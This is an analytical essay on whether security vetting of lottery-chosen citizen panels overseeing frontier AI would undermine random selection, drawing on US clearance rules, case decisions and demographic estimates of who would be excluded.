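# Random selection and security vetting in citizen panels that oversee frontier AI

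## Citizen panels, model secrets and the argument that lottery and vetting conflict

Sortition means choosing the members of a public body by lottery. Ancient Athens filled many offices this way. Since the 1970s, organisers in Europe, North America and Australia have used lotteries to select groups of residents who study a public question, hear from experts and recommend a policy. The largest version, the citizens' assembly, often has around a hundred members. Ireland held one on abortion and France one on climate policy.

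Several writers and institutions now want citizen panels chosen by lottery to have a say over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Such a panel might have to read material that companies and governments keep secret, such as tests of how far a model can help someone build a weapon. People are usually investigated before they are shown secrets, a process called security vetting. Vetting may turn away immigrants, dual citizens, people in debt and people with criminal records more often than others, while a lottery is supposed to give them the same chance as everyone else. No lottery-chosen panel is known to have seen a frontier company's secrets, so most of the evidence on whether a lottery and vetting can be combined comes from juries, government clearance systems, and citizens' assemblies on other subjects.

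### How a lottery produces a panel

Organisers first set the number of seats and the quotas, which give the number or range of seats for each group, such as women, people under 30 or residents of a particular region. They then send invitations to people or addresses picked at random. Those who accept form the pool. A second lottery, called stratified selection, draws a panel from the pool that meets the quotas. Gąsiorowska (2023), in *Sortition and its Principles*, examined 29 European assemblies from 2020 and 2021, which had 70 members on average. In almost 80% of cases the organisers wrote to random households, and they sent about 13,000 invitations on average.

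They need so many because few people say yes. Gąsiorowska puts the usual share at 2 to 5%, and the people who accept tend to be better educated and more politically active than the general public. The second draw is meant to correct for this.

A recent assembly on AI shows how well the correction works. In 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 said they were willing and free to attend for four days, and 40 took part. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), people with a university-level education made up 44.0% of respondents, 49.2% of volunteers and 37.5% of the final panel, so the draw more than offset the volunteers' tilt toward the university-educated. It only partly corrected the shortage of volunteers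 who placed themselves at the right-hand end of the political scale. They were 11.2% of respondents, 6.8% of volunteers and 8.1% of panelists. The 8.1% represents three of the 37 panelists who answered the question, and one more or one fewer would have changed it by almost three points, so a panel of this size resembles the public only roughly even before vetting.

Assemblies already turn some people away. Several of those in Gąsiorowska's study barred politicians, party members and people with a stake in the topic, a kind of screening aimed at the well-connected. Some assemblies admitted only citizens with voting rights, while others took any resident. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on using assemblies to govern personal data, describes the second draw as aiming to mirror the whole population, including non-citizens. An organiser who takes that view will face an early problem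 if the panel has to see government secrets, because citizenship is an important factor in security clearance.

### Why anyone would use a lottery

One justification for random selection is that it gives people equal chances. Nobody votes for panelists, so their authority has to rest on something else, and Gąsiorowska describes the equal chance of selection as a substitute for the equality of votes in an election. Quotas make the chances less equal. If few young men without degrees volunteer, each one who does is much more likely to end up on the panel than a retired teacher. Of the 23 assemblies for which Gąsiorowska had data, 15 gave the people in the final draw chances as equal as the quotas allowed.

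Random selection is also meant to produce a panel that resembles the public. People who see others like themselves on a panel have some reason to accept its conclusions, and a mixed group may notice problems that a uniform one would miss. Assemblies do better on this count. All 21 with usable data passed Gąsiorowska's test of final composition, but the test was lenient. An assembly also passed if it fell short because too few people from some group had applied.

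Random selection is also said to resist capture, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the assembly-promoting organisation DemocracyNext, made the usual case for this on the podcast Denizen. Panelists cannot run for re-election and have no campaign to finance, so lobbyists lack the leverage they have over politicians. Advocates of AI panels rely heavily on this point because AI companies have a lot of money and many reasons to lobby. The argument addresses panelists' incentives but not every route to influence, since a company may well supply their briefing papers.

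### What the proposals would have panels do

In Fortune (2023), the political theorist Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, made an early case for putting questions about AI to randomly chosen citizens. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center (2024) argued that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work, should need a "democratic greenlight" because a company's board cannot represent everyone the technology would affect. The assemblies that have met on AI have had more modest assignments, including two that required no company secrets. EPFL's panelists wrote 20 proposals on matters such as schooling, work and labelling. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends on how their county government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age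 of AI*.

The most detailed American plan is in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Tech Policy Press), by the legal scholar Frazier (2026). He proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected people who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. A "constitution" here is the document in which a company sets out the values and rules its model should follow. The Council would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies could ignore the choice, but only models trained on one of the three would qualify for federal contracts.

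Council members would need few secrets for this, because anyone can read a constitution and form an opinion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would do the technical work. It would examine how models trained on each constitution behave and call for a review when capabilities changed. Secrecy would become an issue if CAISI told the Council that a constitution had become unsafe, based on confidential evidence. Frazier does not say whether the members would then have to take its word or ask to see the evidence.

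In Britain, Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026) recommends a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. The recommendation came from a one-day event in March 2026, where 99 people from government, health care, finance, universities and the wider public worked at 13 tables. People at several tables arrived at the idea independently. The university's summary, *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, addresses the recommendation to the UK Government. The university has an interest in the recommendation because it proposes itself as the assembly's institutional partner. The participants discussed health data, children's online safety and algorithms in public services, and the organisers left national security to be treated separately. An assembly with that agenda could work almost entirely from open evidence, and would need model secrets only if its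 remit later grew to include the safety of frontier systems.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a more demanding role. Landemore and Tang observe that AI companies, and the governments of the United States and China, might each be willing to slow down if they could be sure that the others would. They lack that assurance, which in Landemore and Tang's account requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. The paper proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of the companies and of national governments, help set the pace. An assembly probably could not vouch for anyone's restraint without knowing a good deal about what the companies had built, so of these plans, this one brings members closest to model secrets.

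Some designs take no account of secrecy. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne imagines parallel citizen juries on different aspects of advanced AI, including one for safety review, with an open ledger of every hearing, vote and expert brief. Openness suits a jury on economic policy, but a safety jury that published every expert brief would eventually publish a working method for misusing AI.

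### The secrets, and the people who see them now

"Model secrets" covers several kinds of non-public material, some much more harmful if leaked than others. One kind is the results of dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can, for instance, guide a novice through growing a pathogen or break into a protected network. Companies often publish the main findings but withhold the exact questions, the transcripts and the techniques that drew out the worst answers, because these could serve as instructions.

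Safeguard weaknesses are known ways around a model's refusals or the monitoring meant to catch misuse. Leaking them could hurt people within hours, and the danger lasts until the company fixes them. Training methods are the data, algorithms and engineering behind a model. Rivals and foreign governments would like them, but leaking them would not directly help anyone carry out an attack.

Company staff see this material. Government testers at CAISI and at Britain's AI Security Institute see some of it when they examine models under agreements with the developers. Private evaluators may soon see more. Landemore and Tang recount that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge within hours. All of these people get access through a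 job or a contract, not by lottery.

Much of the material is commercial property that no government has classified. People usually have to sign an employment contract or a confidentiality agreement to see it. A security clearance, which is a government's formal decision that a person is eligible to see classified information, is legally required only when the government has classified the material.

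### The argument in four premises

The conflict between the lottery and the vetting can be set out like this:

1. The panel needs model secrets to judge well.
2. People who see model secrets must pass security vetting.
3. Vetting removes some groups more than others.
4. Removing those groups defeats the purpose of the lottery.

If all four premises are true, a panel can be properly informed or it can be the kind of panel the lottery was meant to produce, but not both. Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting or weakening at least one premise. Weakening one is easier than rejecting it, because all four can hold to different degrees.

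Whether vetting is necessary is partly a matter of choice, since a company could show its own unclassified material to panelists who had only signed a confidentiality agreement. Whether it should depends on how much risk panelists add and how much of it vetting removes. The claim that vetting removes some groups more than others is empirical. Clearance decisions depend on factors such as foreign ties, unpaid debts and criminal conduct, none of which is spread evenly across the population, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

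How much vetting damages the lottery's purpose depends on which justification for the lottery one cares about. Vetting immediately undermines equal chances, because a person it rejects has no chance of a seat, and finding a substitute does nothing for her. Resemblance may survive if the substitute is similar enough to her, though it is unclear how similar is enough. Resistance to capture also suffers, because whoever does the vetting gains some control over who sits, and the likely vetter is a government agency with its own views about AI. This would be a serious difficulty for Landemore and Tang's assembly, which could hardly claim independence from national governments if one of them decided which members were fit to serve.

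### Does a panel need the secrets?

The argument depends on the claim that a panel must see secret material, which many people who favour citizens' assemblies would deny. They think an assembly should decide questions of value: what society wants from AI, which risks it refuses to run, and how to share the burdens. In France's climate convention, for example, the government gave 150 citizens a target for cutting emissions, and they argued about which measures would reach it fairly. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore would ask the world's population three questions of the same type, which people can answer without reading test transcripts: what AI should do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it.

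*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by One Project, a group that campaigns for economic democracy, proposes an institution based on this division of labour. Lottery-chosen assemblies would set binding red lines and standards for deployment, and a technical body answerable to them would turn these into detailed rules and apply them. One Project adds that the assembly would not approve individual classified operations, just as Congress does not approve individual military missions.

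The time that assemblies take also supports this view. Gąsiorowska cites OECD figures showing that the average citizens' assembly meets for 18.8 days over 47 weeks. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in its model needs a decision the same day. An assembly could set rules in advance for what officials may do in such an emergency and judge afterwards whether they followed them, but it would be no use during the emergency itself.

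But a panel that judges companies afterwards still needs to know model secrets. Suppose a rule barred companies from releasing any model that gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and a company released one. To decide whether the company broke the rule or made an honest mistake, the panel would have to know what the company's staff had found before the release, which is a model secret. The comparison with Congress supports this, because Congress has committees that inquire into secret operations.

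Values are also harder to separate from facts than the division of labour requires. A test might find that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a hazardous laboratory procedure from 10% to 15%. The assembly chose the term "serious help", so if experts alone decide whether this result qualifies, they take over part of the decision that belonged to the citizens. Sending the question back to the panel solves this and may not reveal much secret information, since the panel needs the two percentages and a fair account of how far to trust them, but not the procedure itself.

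The panel's decision then depends heavily on who writes the fair account. A panel with the power to approve or block a deployment should not base its decision on a summary by the company that wants to deploy. The company could lie, but omission is the greater worry. If it ran 40 tests and its model did badly on three, it could describe the other 37 accurately, and a reader who did not know about the missing three could not ask for them. Landemore and Tang make a related complaint about the new evaluators. Because the companies engage them and also define the risk thresholds they apply, their findings cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. If those findings cannot convince a competitor with its own laboratory, they should not satisfy a panel of laypeople either.

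Experts who answer to the panel could examine the raw material and report on it, so that panelists could work from summaries the company didn't write. Frazier relies on CAISI for technical evaluation, and One Project on its technical body. This is a strong reply, because it means that someone the panel has reason to trust must see the secrets, but the panelists themselves need not. TheVERY same question of trust then applies to the experts. Government testers work for governments, and Landemore and Tang describe Washington and Beijing as each afraid that restraint will give the other an advantage. Independent specialists often come from the industry they assess, or hope to work in it. A panel that can never check its experts' report against the raw material depends on them much as it would have depended on the company.

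Direct access would help mainly as a check on whoever explains the test records to the panel. Raw records are long and technical, and most panelists would still need someone to explain them after three months of briefing. But a panelist who can ask for the full list of tests, pick two or three and see the records behind them makes selective reporting risky, even if she understands only part of what she reads. For that purpose she needs test results and an account of known safeguard weaknesses, perhaps with the operative details blacked out. She would seldom need training methods and would almost never need working instructions for getting past a safeguard.

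So the premise is false for most of the proposed panels and for all of those described above that have met. A weaker form of it holds for a panel that approves deployments, investigates a failure or certifies that companies are keeping to an agreed pace. A panel that approves deployments would also have to be a standing one, because companies release models far faster than anyone could recruit a new assembly for each one. Its members would have access for months or years, and security officials are most likely to insist on vetting people who have access for that long.

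## What security vetting looks for and how it decides

In the United States, a single set of rules, Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), governs who may see classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, issued it to replace several older standards, and it took effect on 8 June 2017. It is still in force. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, a 2026 guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, treats it as the current standard, and Defense Department judges were deciding cases under it in August 2026.

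ODNI's directive *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) applies to anyone who needs classified access to do work for the executive branch, including consultants and outside experts. It exempts members of Congress and federal judges appointed by the president, but not citizens chosen by lottery. Panel members who read classified test results for a federal agency would probably have to go through the same process as a defence contractor's engineers, unless Congress decided otherwise.

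### How an adjudicator weighs a case

SEAD 4 has 13 guidelines, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct (mostly honesty), finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities, and the use of information technology. Each guideline explains why its subject matters, then lists facts that may disqualify a person and facts that may mitigate the concern.

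The adjudicator, the official who decides the case, must judge the "whole person". Nine factors guide this judgement, including how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was at the time, whether they have changed since, and whether someone could use the conduct to pressure them. Under this individual adjudication, two people with the same trait can get different results. A categorical bar excludes everyone with the trait, so officials only have to establish that a person has it.

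Individual adjudication still favours the government. An adjudicator may approve someone only if access is "clearly consistent" with national security, and must resolve any doubt against the applicant. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01240*, a decision by a Defense Department administrative judge, Harvey (2026) explains how this works when a contractor's employee contests a refusal. The government must produce some evidence of a disqualifying fact, but need not show that the fact is more likely than not. The applicant must then overcome the concern, with a strong presumption against him. Walsh and colleagues tell applicants that no single issue is automatically disqualifying. This slightly overstates their chances, because the directive lets an adjudicator refuse someone over a single concern and federal law imposes a few outright bars.

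Vetting continues after approval. In May 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency dropped periodic reinvestigations of contractors because it now vets them continuously (DCSA, 2026). A panelist who passed and then stopped paying her bills could lose her access halfway through her term.

### Foreign relatives and foreign passports

The directive treats foreign influence and foreign preference as separate concerns. Foreign influence covers ties that somebody else could exploit, such as a brother whom a foreign police force could arrest, even if the applicant has done nothing wrong. Foreign preference covers the applicant's own acts on behalf of another country, such as taking a post in its government.

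Harvey's case shows that an applicant can be vulnerable to foreign pressure without preferring a foreign country. The applicant was a 43-year-old translator who had fled Iraq after terrorists bombed his shop. He came to the United States as a refugee in 2008, became a citizen in 2016, and wanted to work in Iraq for an American contractor. He had renewed his Iraqi passport after becoming a citizen, but Harvey did not count this as preferring Iraq, because the man thought the passport would make it safer to visit his parents. However, the man telephoned his mother three or four times a week, and Harvey concluded that terrorists might threaten his family to get classified information. Harvey refused the clearance in August 2026, partly for this reason, and stated that the decision was not a judgement on the man's loyalty.

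Before 2017, the passport alone could have led to a denial. William Henderson, a former clearance investigator, writes on ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, that the older rules counted any use of a foreign citizenship against an applicant who had become an American, whatever the other country was. A Canadian-American who refused to give up her Canadian passport could not mitigate the concern, although a separate, more lenient standard already covered some of the most sensitive intelligence. *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (ClearanceJobs, 2017) called the change "major and largely unnoticed".

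Under SEAD 4, dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone. The government must show a conflict with American interests or an attempt to hide the foreign tie. A dual citizen may keep and use a foreign passport but must report it, and must use a U.S. passport to enter and leave the United States.

The change helped a Spanish-born engineering professor who applied for his first clearance in 2023. Hale (2026) granted it in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, even though the professor kept his Spanish passport, had advised bodies funded by the Spanish government, and had started companies with two Chinese former students. By the time of the decision, one student had left the company they shared and the other had cut the professor's role in theirs. The professor resigned from two Spanish advisory boards after his hearing, while he could still submit evidence. Hale also gave weight to the professor's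 American home, assets and family, and to an award from the US government.

The professor waited almost 35 months for that decision. Members of the council that Frazier proposes would serve for two years, so a panelist with a similar case could finish her term before anyone decided whether she could read the files. Most cases never reach a hearing and should move faster, but a panel could not start on time if it had to wait for its most complicated case.

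### Debt and criminal records

ODNI gives two reasons for looking at financial problems. Someone who does not pay what they owe may lack self-control or ignore rules, and someone in financial trouble may be tempted to break the law for money. These reasons do not establish whether debt predicts spying. Unexplained wealth is also a concern because it may come from crime.

The guidelines can excuse debts with causes largely beyond a person's control, such as job loss, divorce, medical emergencies or predatory lending. But the person must also have acted responsibly afterwards, for example by setting up a payment plan, getting credit counselling or disputing a bill with documents. The translator, who owed $109,131 on 19 overdue debts and earned $44,200 a year, had done none of this. Nobody could have expected him to clear the total quickly, but Harvey held it against him that he had not started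 paying even one or two of the smaller debts.

The translator had also answered "no" when the application form asked about debts in collection, and told the judge he had been "taking a shortcut". Harvey treated this as a separate ground for refusal. People who apply for defence jobs have reason to learn how seriously investigators take that form, but a panelist who has received an unexpected letter about a lottery may not. She could be refused clearance for leaving out a manageable debt.

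Past crimes count because they cast doubt on a person's judgement and willingness to follow rules. They can count even if the person was never convicted or charged. Being on probation or parole is a concern in itself. The main mitigating facts are time without another offence and signs of rehabilitation, such as steady work, education, restitution or community involvement.

### Legal bars and the citizenship rule

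Congress limits agencies' discretion in individual cases. A 2008 law known as the Bond Amendment forbids agencies to clear anyone who unlawfully uses a controlled substance or is addicted to one, and they cannot waive this ban. Because federal law defines which substances are controlled, the ban can apply to people who use cannabis in states that allow it.

The Bond Amendment sets further bars on access to three kinds of especially sensitive material: Sensitive Compartmented Information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods; special access programmes, which have extra restrictions; and Restricted Data, which is largely about nuclear weapons. The bars apply to people who were sentenced to more than a year in prison and served at least a year, people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and people whom a court or agency has declared mentally incompetent. An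 agency can waive these bars if it would otherwise have approved the person. The bars could affect an AI panel because a test of whether a model helps someone design a nuclear weapon might well contain Restricted Data.

The citizenship rule excludes far more people. Executive Order 12968, which sets the basic conditions for access to classified information, reserves clearances for US citizens. Even a temporary Secret clearance requires acceptable proof of citizenship, according to ClearanceJobs' *National Security Gaps Created Slow Clearance Processing Times* (2018). An agency can give a non-citizen limited access if it has a compelling need for her special expertise, but panelists drawn by lottery aren't chosen for their expertise.

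Some assemblies invite all residents. If one of them then required clearances, the citizenship rule would work almost exactly like a categorical bar, excluding non-citizens before any adjudicator considered their files under SEAD 4's whole-person judgement.

### What 486 denials cited

The only published breakdown of clearance denials by reason is in an October 2017 letter to Representative Elijah Cummings from the director of the Defense Security Service, which then managed security for defence contractors. The breakdown covers 486 contractor employees whom the Defense Department denied clearance that year, all of whom had earlier received a decision on temporary access.

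| Reason cited | Number of the 486 denials |
|---|---|
| Finances | 378 |
| Personal conduct | 102 |
| Drug use | 66 |
| Criminal conduct | 63 |
| Foreign influence | 33 |
| Foreign preference | 23 |
| Alcohol | 21 |
| Sexual behaviour | 3 |
| Psychological conditions | 2 |

The counts add up to 691 because some denials had several reasons. Finances appeared in 78% of the cases and foreign influence in 7%. The letter does not give the number of applicants with debts or foreign relatives, so these percentages cannot show how often either group is denied clearance. There is no good figure elsewhere either. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a 2026 article by Jones on a recruitment site, points out that ODNI has released no report on clearance decisions since April 2020.

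The low count for foreign influence may not hold for a lottery, which would reach people who normally stay out of the system. Contractors need employees they can put to work, so they have a reason not to sponsor someone whose parents live in Beijing, and that person has a reason to look for another job. The 23 denials for foreign preference are also a poor guide to the present, because the stricter rule on dual citizens was in force until June of that year.

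According to the letter, the agency had granted temporary access to 165 of the 486, and in 151 of those cases it did so only because the applicant had not disclosed relevant information.

### Four panelists

Four invented people show how the rules might work on a real panel. Each has agreed to serve and needs a clearance.

A 45-year-old nurse moved from Chengdu to Ohio at 25 and became a US citizen at 34. She has two children and a mortgage. Her parents, retired teachers, still live in Chengdu, and she calls them every Sunday and visits most years. An adjudicator would probably refuse her clearance. In a similar case, the Department of Defense (2018) refused a man who had been a citizen since 1998, because he was in frequent contact with his father and two sisters in China and visited them almost every year.

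Her good character would not help much. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026), the Pentagon's appeal board overturned a judge's decision to grant a clearance to an American-born defence contractor employee in his mid-twenties. His parents lived in Taiwan. The board said his "conduct and character are not an issue", but it worried that even a person of excellent character might put his parents' safety first. Both parents were retired and neither had links to the Taiwanese government, but the board gave little weight to that. It would probably treat two retired teachers in Chengdu the same way.

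The nurse could do little to improve her chances, since she can't end her family ties the way the professor could resign from his boards. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00963* (2026) upheld the refusal of a security clearance to a Russian-born engineer who had four children, a house and a church in the United States. He had reduced contact with his relatives in Russia while his case was pending, but this counted little in his favor. For someone with close family in a hostile country, individual adjudication can come close to a categorical bar. These are contested cases, however, and some people with parents in China may pass without a hearing, though nobody has published figures on how many.

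A 37-year-old man committed a burglary at 22. He served 14 months of a two-year sentence and has since held the same warehouse job for nine years. He has a good chance of getting an ordinary clearance, because the crime is old and his record since then is evidence of rehabilitation. He would still have to report it, because applicants must disclose any felony charge they have ever faced. The Bond Amendment would also keep him from Restricted Data and the other especially sensitive material unless the agency gave him a waiver, which he would not need if he had served only ten months.

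A mother might owe a hospital $30,000 after her son's emergency surgery. If she has agreed to pay $150 a month and keeps to it, an adjudicator should approve her. If she has ignored the hospital's letters, the adjudicator may well refuse her, although the debt is the same size and she is no more to blame for the surgery. The outcome depends a good deal on whether she knew how to negotiate with a hospital.

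The last panelist was born in Boston to an Irish mother and has had an Irish passport since childhood, which he uses to get through Dublin airport faster. Before 2017 he might have had to surrender it. Now he should pass vetting easily if he reports the passport and uses his American one to enter and leave the United States, because his Irish citizenship comes from his mother and Ireland poses little security risk.

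| Panelist | Likely decision under SEAD 4 | What it depends on most | Categorical bar that would exclude them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Refusal | Her closeness to parents in China | Close relatives in China |
| Man with a felony | Approval, with a waiver for the most sensitive material | Fifteen years without another offence | Any felony conviction |
| Mother with medical debt | Approval | Whether she is dealing with the debt | Any debt in collection |
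| Irish-American | Approval | Whether he reports the passport | Dual citizenship |

Four categorical bars would remove all four panelists, while the guidelines would probably remove only the nurse. China does not recognise dual nationality, so the nurse lost her Chinese citizenship when she became an American. On its own, a rule against dual citizens would therefore admit her and exclude the Irish-American, whereas an adjudicator would probably do the opposite.

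Individual adjudication has biases of its own. To overcome foreign ties, an applicant can point to deep roots in the United States, and judges count property as part of the evidence. Hale noted that the professor owned a home and had substantial assets. The appeal board noted that the young man with parents in Taiwan had few assets in either country. A 24-year-old renter with relatives abroad has less such evidence than a 50-year-old homeowner, even if she is just as loyal.

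An adjudicator can sometimes approve a doubtful case with conditions, such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. According to Jones, the Defense Department offers this for only five of the 13 guidelines. Those five include finances and criminal conduct but not foreign influence, so conditional approval could help the mother or the man with the felony but not the nurse.

An agency can also waive a serious concern, but only if the benefit of giving that person access clearly outweighs the risk. A scientist with rare skills might meet this test, but a panelist chosen by lottery would struggle to, because the organisers can replace anyone who leaves by drawing another name.

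## Who would be screened out of a random panel

If a lottery gave every adult US citizen the same chance of a seat, a panel of 100 would have on average about ten naturalised citizens, about eight people with a felony conviction, and between 20 and 33 people with a debt in collections. Nobody knows how many would hold a second passport. Automatically excluding people with these traits would change the panel a great deal. Assessing each person individually would probably exclude far fewer, but the best evidence on this comes from people who had already gone into defence work.

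### Naturalised and dual citizens

The United States has roughly 250 million adult citizens. *The U.S. Electorate’s Changing Racial and Ethnic Makeup* (Lopez, Fahmy and colleagues, 2026) projects that 61% are White, 16% Hispanic, 12% Black and 5% Asian, counting Hispanics of any race only as Hispanic. In 2024, 97% of White adult citizens had been citizens from birth, as had 91% of Black, 77% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian adult citizens. Multiplying each group's population share by its share of citizens from birth lets us estimate how barring naturalised citizens would change a panel's racial and ethnic makeup, assuming that organisers fill the empty seats at random from everyone else.

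| Group | Average seats out of 100 | Seats lost to the bar | Seats after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 61.3 | 1.8 | 66.1 |
| Hispanic | 15.6 | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Black | 12.3 | 1.1 | 12.4 |
| Asian | 5.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

People of other or several races hold the remaining seats. The bar removes about ten people. White panelists gain almost five seats because few of them are immigrants, while Asian panelists lose more than half of their seats.

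Barring naturalised citizens would make a panel a little younger and, if anything, a little poorer. Naturalised citizens had a median family income of $92,870 in 2022, against $84,000 for adult citizens born in the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 10 eligible voters in the U.S. are naturalized citizens* (2024). They were also slightly more likely to have a bachelor's degree and much less likely to be under 30.

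The citizenship rule would exclude some people from a panel open to all residents before anyone considered naturalisation. Lopez and colleagues report that 25% of Asian and 21% of Hispanic residents are not citizens, compared with 4% of Black and 1% of White residents. These shares include children, so they can't be used directly to calculate how many panel seats each group would lose.

Dual citizenship is much harder to estimate, because the Census Bureau's main surveys ask whether someone is a US citizen but not whether they are also a citizen of another country. The number of naturalised citizens is a poor substitute. China and India, the birthplaces of about 15% of naturalised adults, do not let people keep their nationality after they become Americans, while Mexico, the birthplace of another 15%, does. Many people born in the United States also have a second citizenship through a parent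 or grandparent, like the Irish-American in the earlier example, and immigration statistics do not count them. A bar on dual citizens might remove fewer than ten panelists or more than ten.

### Felony convictions

A felony is a crime that usually carries a possible sentence of more than a year in prison. Felonies range from some drug possession offenses to homicide. Shannon, Uggen and colleagues (2017) estimated in *The Growth, Scope, and Spatial Distribution of People With Felony Records* that 19 million people had a felony conviction as of 2010.

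| Group | Share with a felony conviction, 2010 |
|---|---|
| All adults | 8.1% |
| Men | 12.8% |
| Black adults | 23.4% |
| Black men | 33.0% |

The overall figure and the figure for men imply a rate of just under 4% for women. The rate for non-Black adults was about 6%.

No national register of these people exists, so Shannon and colleagues built their estimate from yearly counts going back to 1948. They added up the people who had left prison or entered felony probation or jail, then subtracted those who had probably died, been deported or returned to the system, since a returning offender would otherwise count twice. The result depends heavily on the assumed reoffending rate, and they chose high rates to avoid overcounting. The estimate is now 16 years old and has no separate figures for Hispanic adults. It measures punishment, which also reflects how police and courts treat different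 groups.

At these rates, a bar on felony convictions would remove about eight people from a panel of 100 drawn from today's adult citizens, six of them men. Almost three of the eight would be Black, although Black people would hold 12 of the 100 seats. If six of the 12 Black members were men, two of those men would be removed. Once all eight people had been replaced, the panel would have about ten Black members.

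Some of the 19 million could not have served on a panel even without vetting, because about 4.5 million were still in prison or on probation or parole. People who had finished their sentences made up 6.2% of adults and 18.1% of Black adults, so six to eight lost seats is a reasonable range.

The conviction data do not include income, but education is a rough proxy for it. Shannon and colleagues cite research by the sociologist Becky Pettit, which found that among men aged 20 to 34, the cumulative risk of imprisonment was 68% for Black men without a high school diploma, 21% for Black men with one, and 28% for White men without one. A bar on felony convictions would therefore disproportionately exclude men with little education, whom assemblies already find hard to recruit.

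Only 3.1% of adults and 9.6% of Black adults have been to prison, far fewer than have a felony conviction. The Bond Amendment's bar on access to especially sensitive material applies only to people who served at least a year, so it would affect about three panelists at most.

### Debt in collections

A debt goes into collections when the lender writes it off or someone starts chasing an unpaid bill. A credit card account usually reaches collections after 180 days without payment, according to *Debt in America* (Braga, McKernan and colleagues, 2025), the technical guide to a debt database at the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation.

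Route Fifty (2021), a news site for state and local government, reported from an earlier edition of that database that nearly one in three adults with a credit record had a debt in collections. The share was 24% in mostly White communities and 39% in communities where most residents were people of colour. Kansas Health Institute's *Upward Mobility Data Walk* (2026) reports that 20.4% of Kansans had a debt in collections in 2025. Kansas may not be typical, but the two overall figures suggest that a bar on people with such debts would remove roughly 20 to 33 panelists.

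A change in reporting may explain some of the difference between the two figures. In 2022 the three national credit-reporting companies began leaving much medical debt out of their files. Braga and colleagues point out that this reduced the share of people with medical debt on their records, but not necessarily the share who owed it. Seven states also restrict the reporting of medical debt. If vetting relied on credit reports, the mother with the $30,000 hospital bill might be excluded in one state and admitted in another.

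Credit files do not record race, so the 24% and 39% rates describe neighbourhoods, not individuals. Zhong and Andre (2024) also had to compare areas in *Racial Disparities in Overdue Debt Among Older Adults*. They found that people in areas where most residents were Black, Hispanic, Native American, or Asian American or Pacific Islander were more likely to have overdue debts, or owed more, for various kinds of debt. If the 2021 rates held for individuals, a bar would remove about 15 of the 61 White panelists and 15 of the other 39.

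Evidence on income is more limited. AARP Public Policy Institute's *Medical Debt Among Midlife Adults* (2026) compares Americans aged 50 to 64 with and without medical debt in 2023. Of those with debt, 26% had incomes below twice the federal poverty line, compared with 20% of those without. But 42% of those with debt had incomes at least four times the poverty line. Medical debt is not always in collections, since someone may be paying off a hospital bill on time. Still, excluding people for debt would probably remove many middle-class people as well as poorer ones.

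### One hundred seats under categorical bars

Some people have more than one of these traits, so adding the losses together would count them more than once. The total loss is at least the loss from debt alone, which it would equal if everyone who was naturalised or had a felony conviction also had a debt in collections. It is at most the sum of the separate losses, which it would equal if nobody had more than one of the traits.

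| Categorical bar | Average seats lost out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Naturalised citizens | 10 |
| People with a felony conviction | 6 to 8 |
| People with a debt in collections | 20 to 33 |
| Dual citizens | Unknown |
| Naturalised citizens, felony convictions and debt together | 20 to 51 |

Neither limit is realistic. Naturalised citizens have fairly high incomes, so most of them probably have no debts in collections. People with felony convictions often struggle to find work and housing, which makes debt more likely. If the three traits were unrelated, the combined loss would be 32 to 45 seats, and the true figure is probably close to that. A bar on dual citizens would also exclude an unknown number of people born in the United States.

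The three bars would together remove a larger share of Black panelists than of White panelists, however much the traits overlap. With the 2021 neighbourhood rates for debt, they would remove between 39% and 71% of Black panelists and between 24% and 33% of White panelists. The debt rates are the weak point in this calculation. It uses the average for communities of colour, which include Asian and Hispanic neighbourhoods, and the true rate for Black adults could be quite different.

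### How much panels vary by chance

A lottery without quotas rarely matches the population exactly. Black adults, for example, make up 14% of eligible voters, counting those who are also Hispanic or of another race. A panel of 100 drawn at random from eligible voters would have 14 Black members on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.14 × 0.86), or about 3.5 seats. Roughly two-thirds of such panels would have between 11 and 17.

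A bar on felony convictions would lower that average from 14 to about 11.7. The drop is smaller than one standard deviation, so nobody could tell from a single panel with 11 Black members whether the bar or chance had lowered the number.

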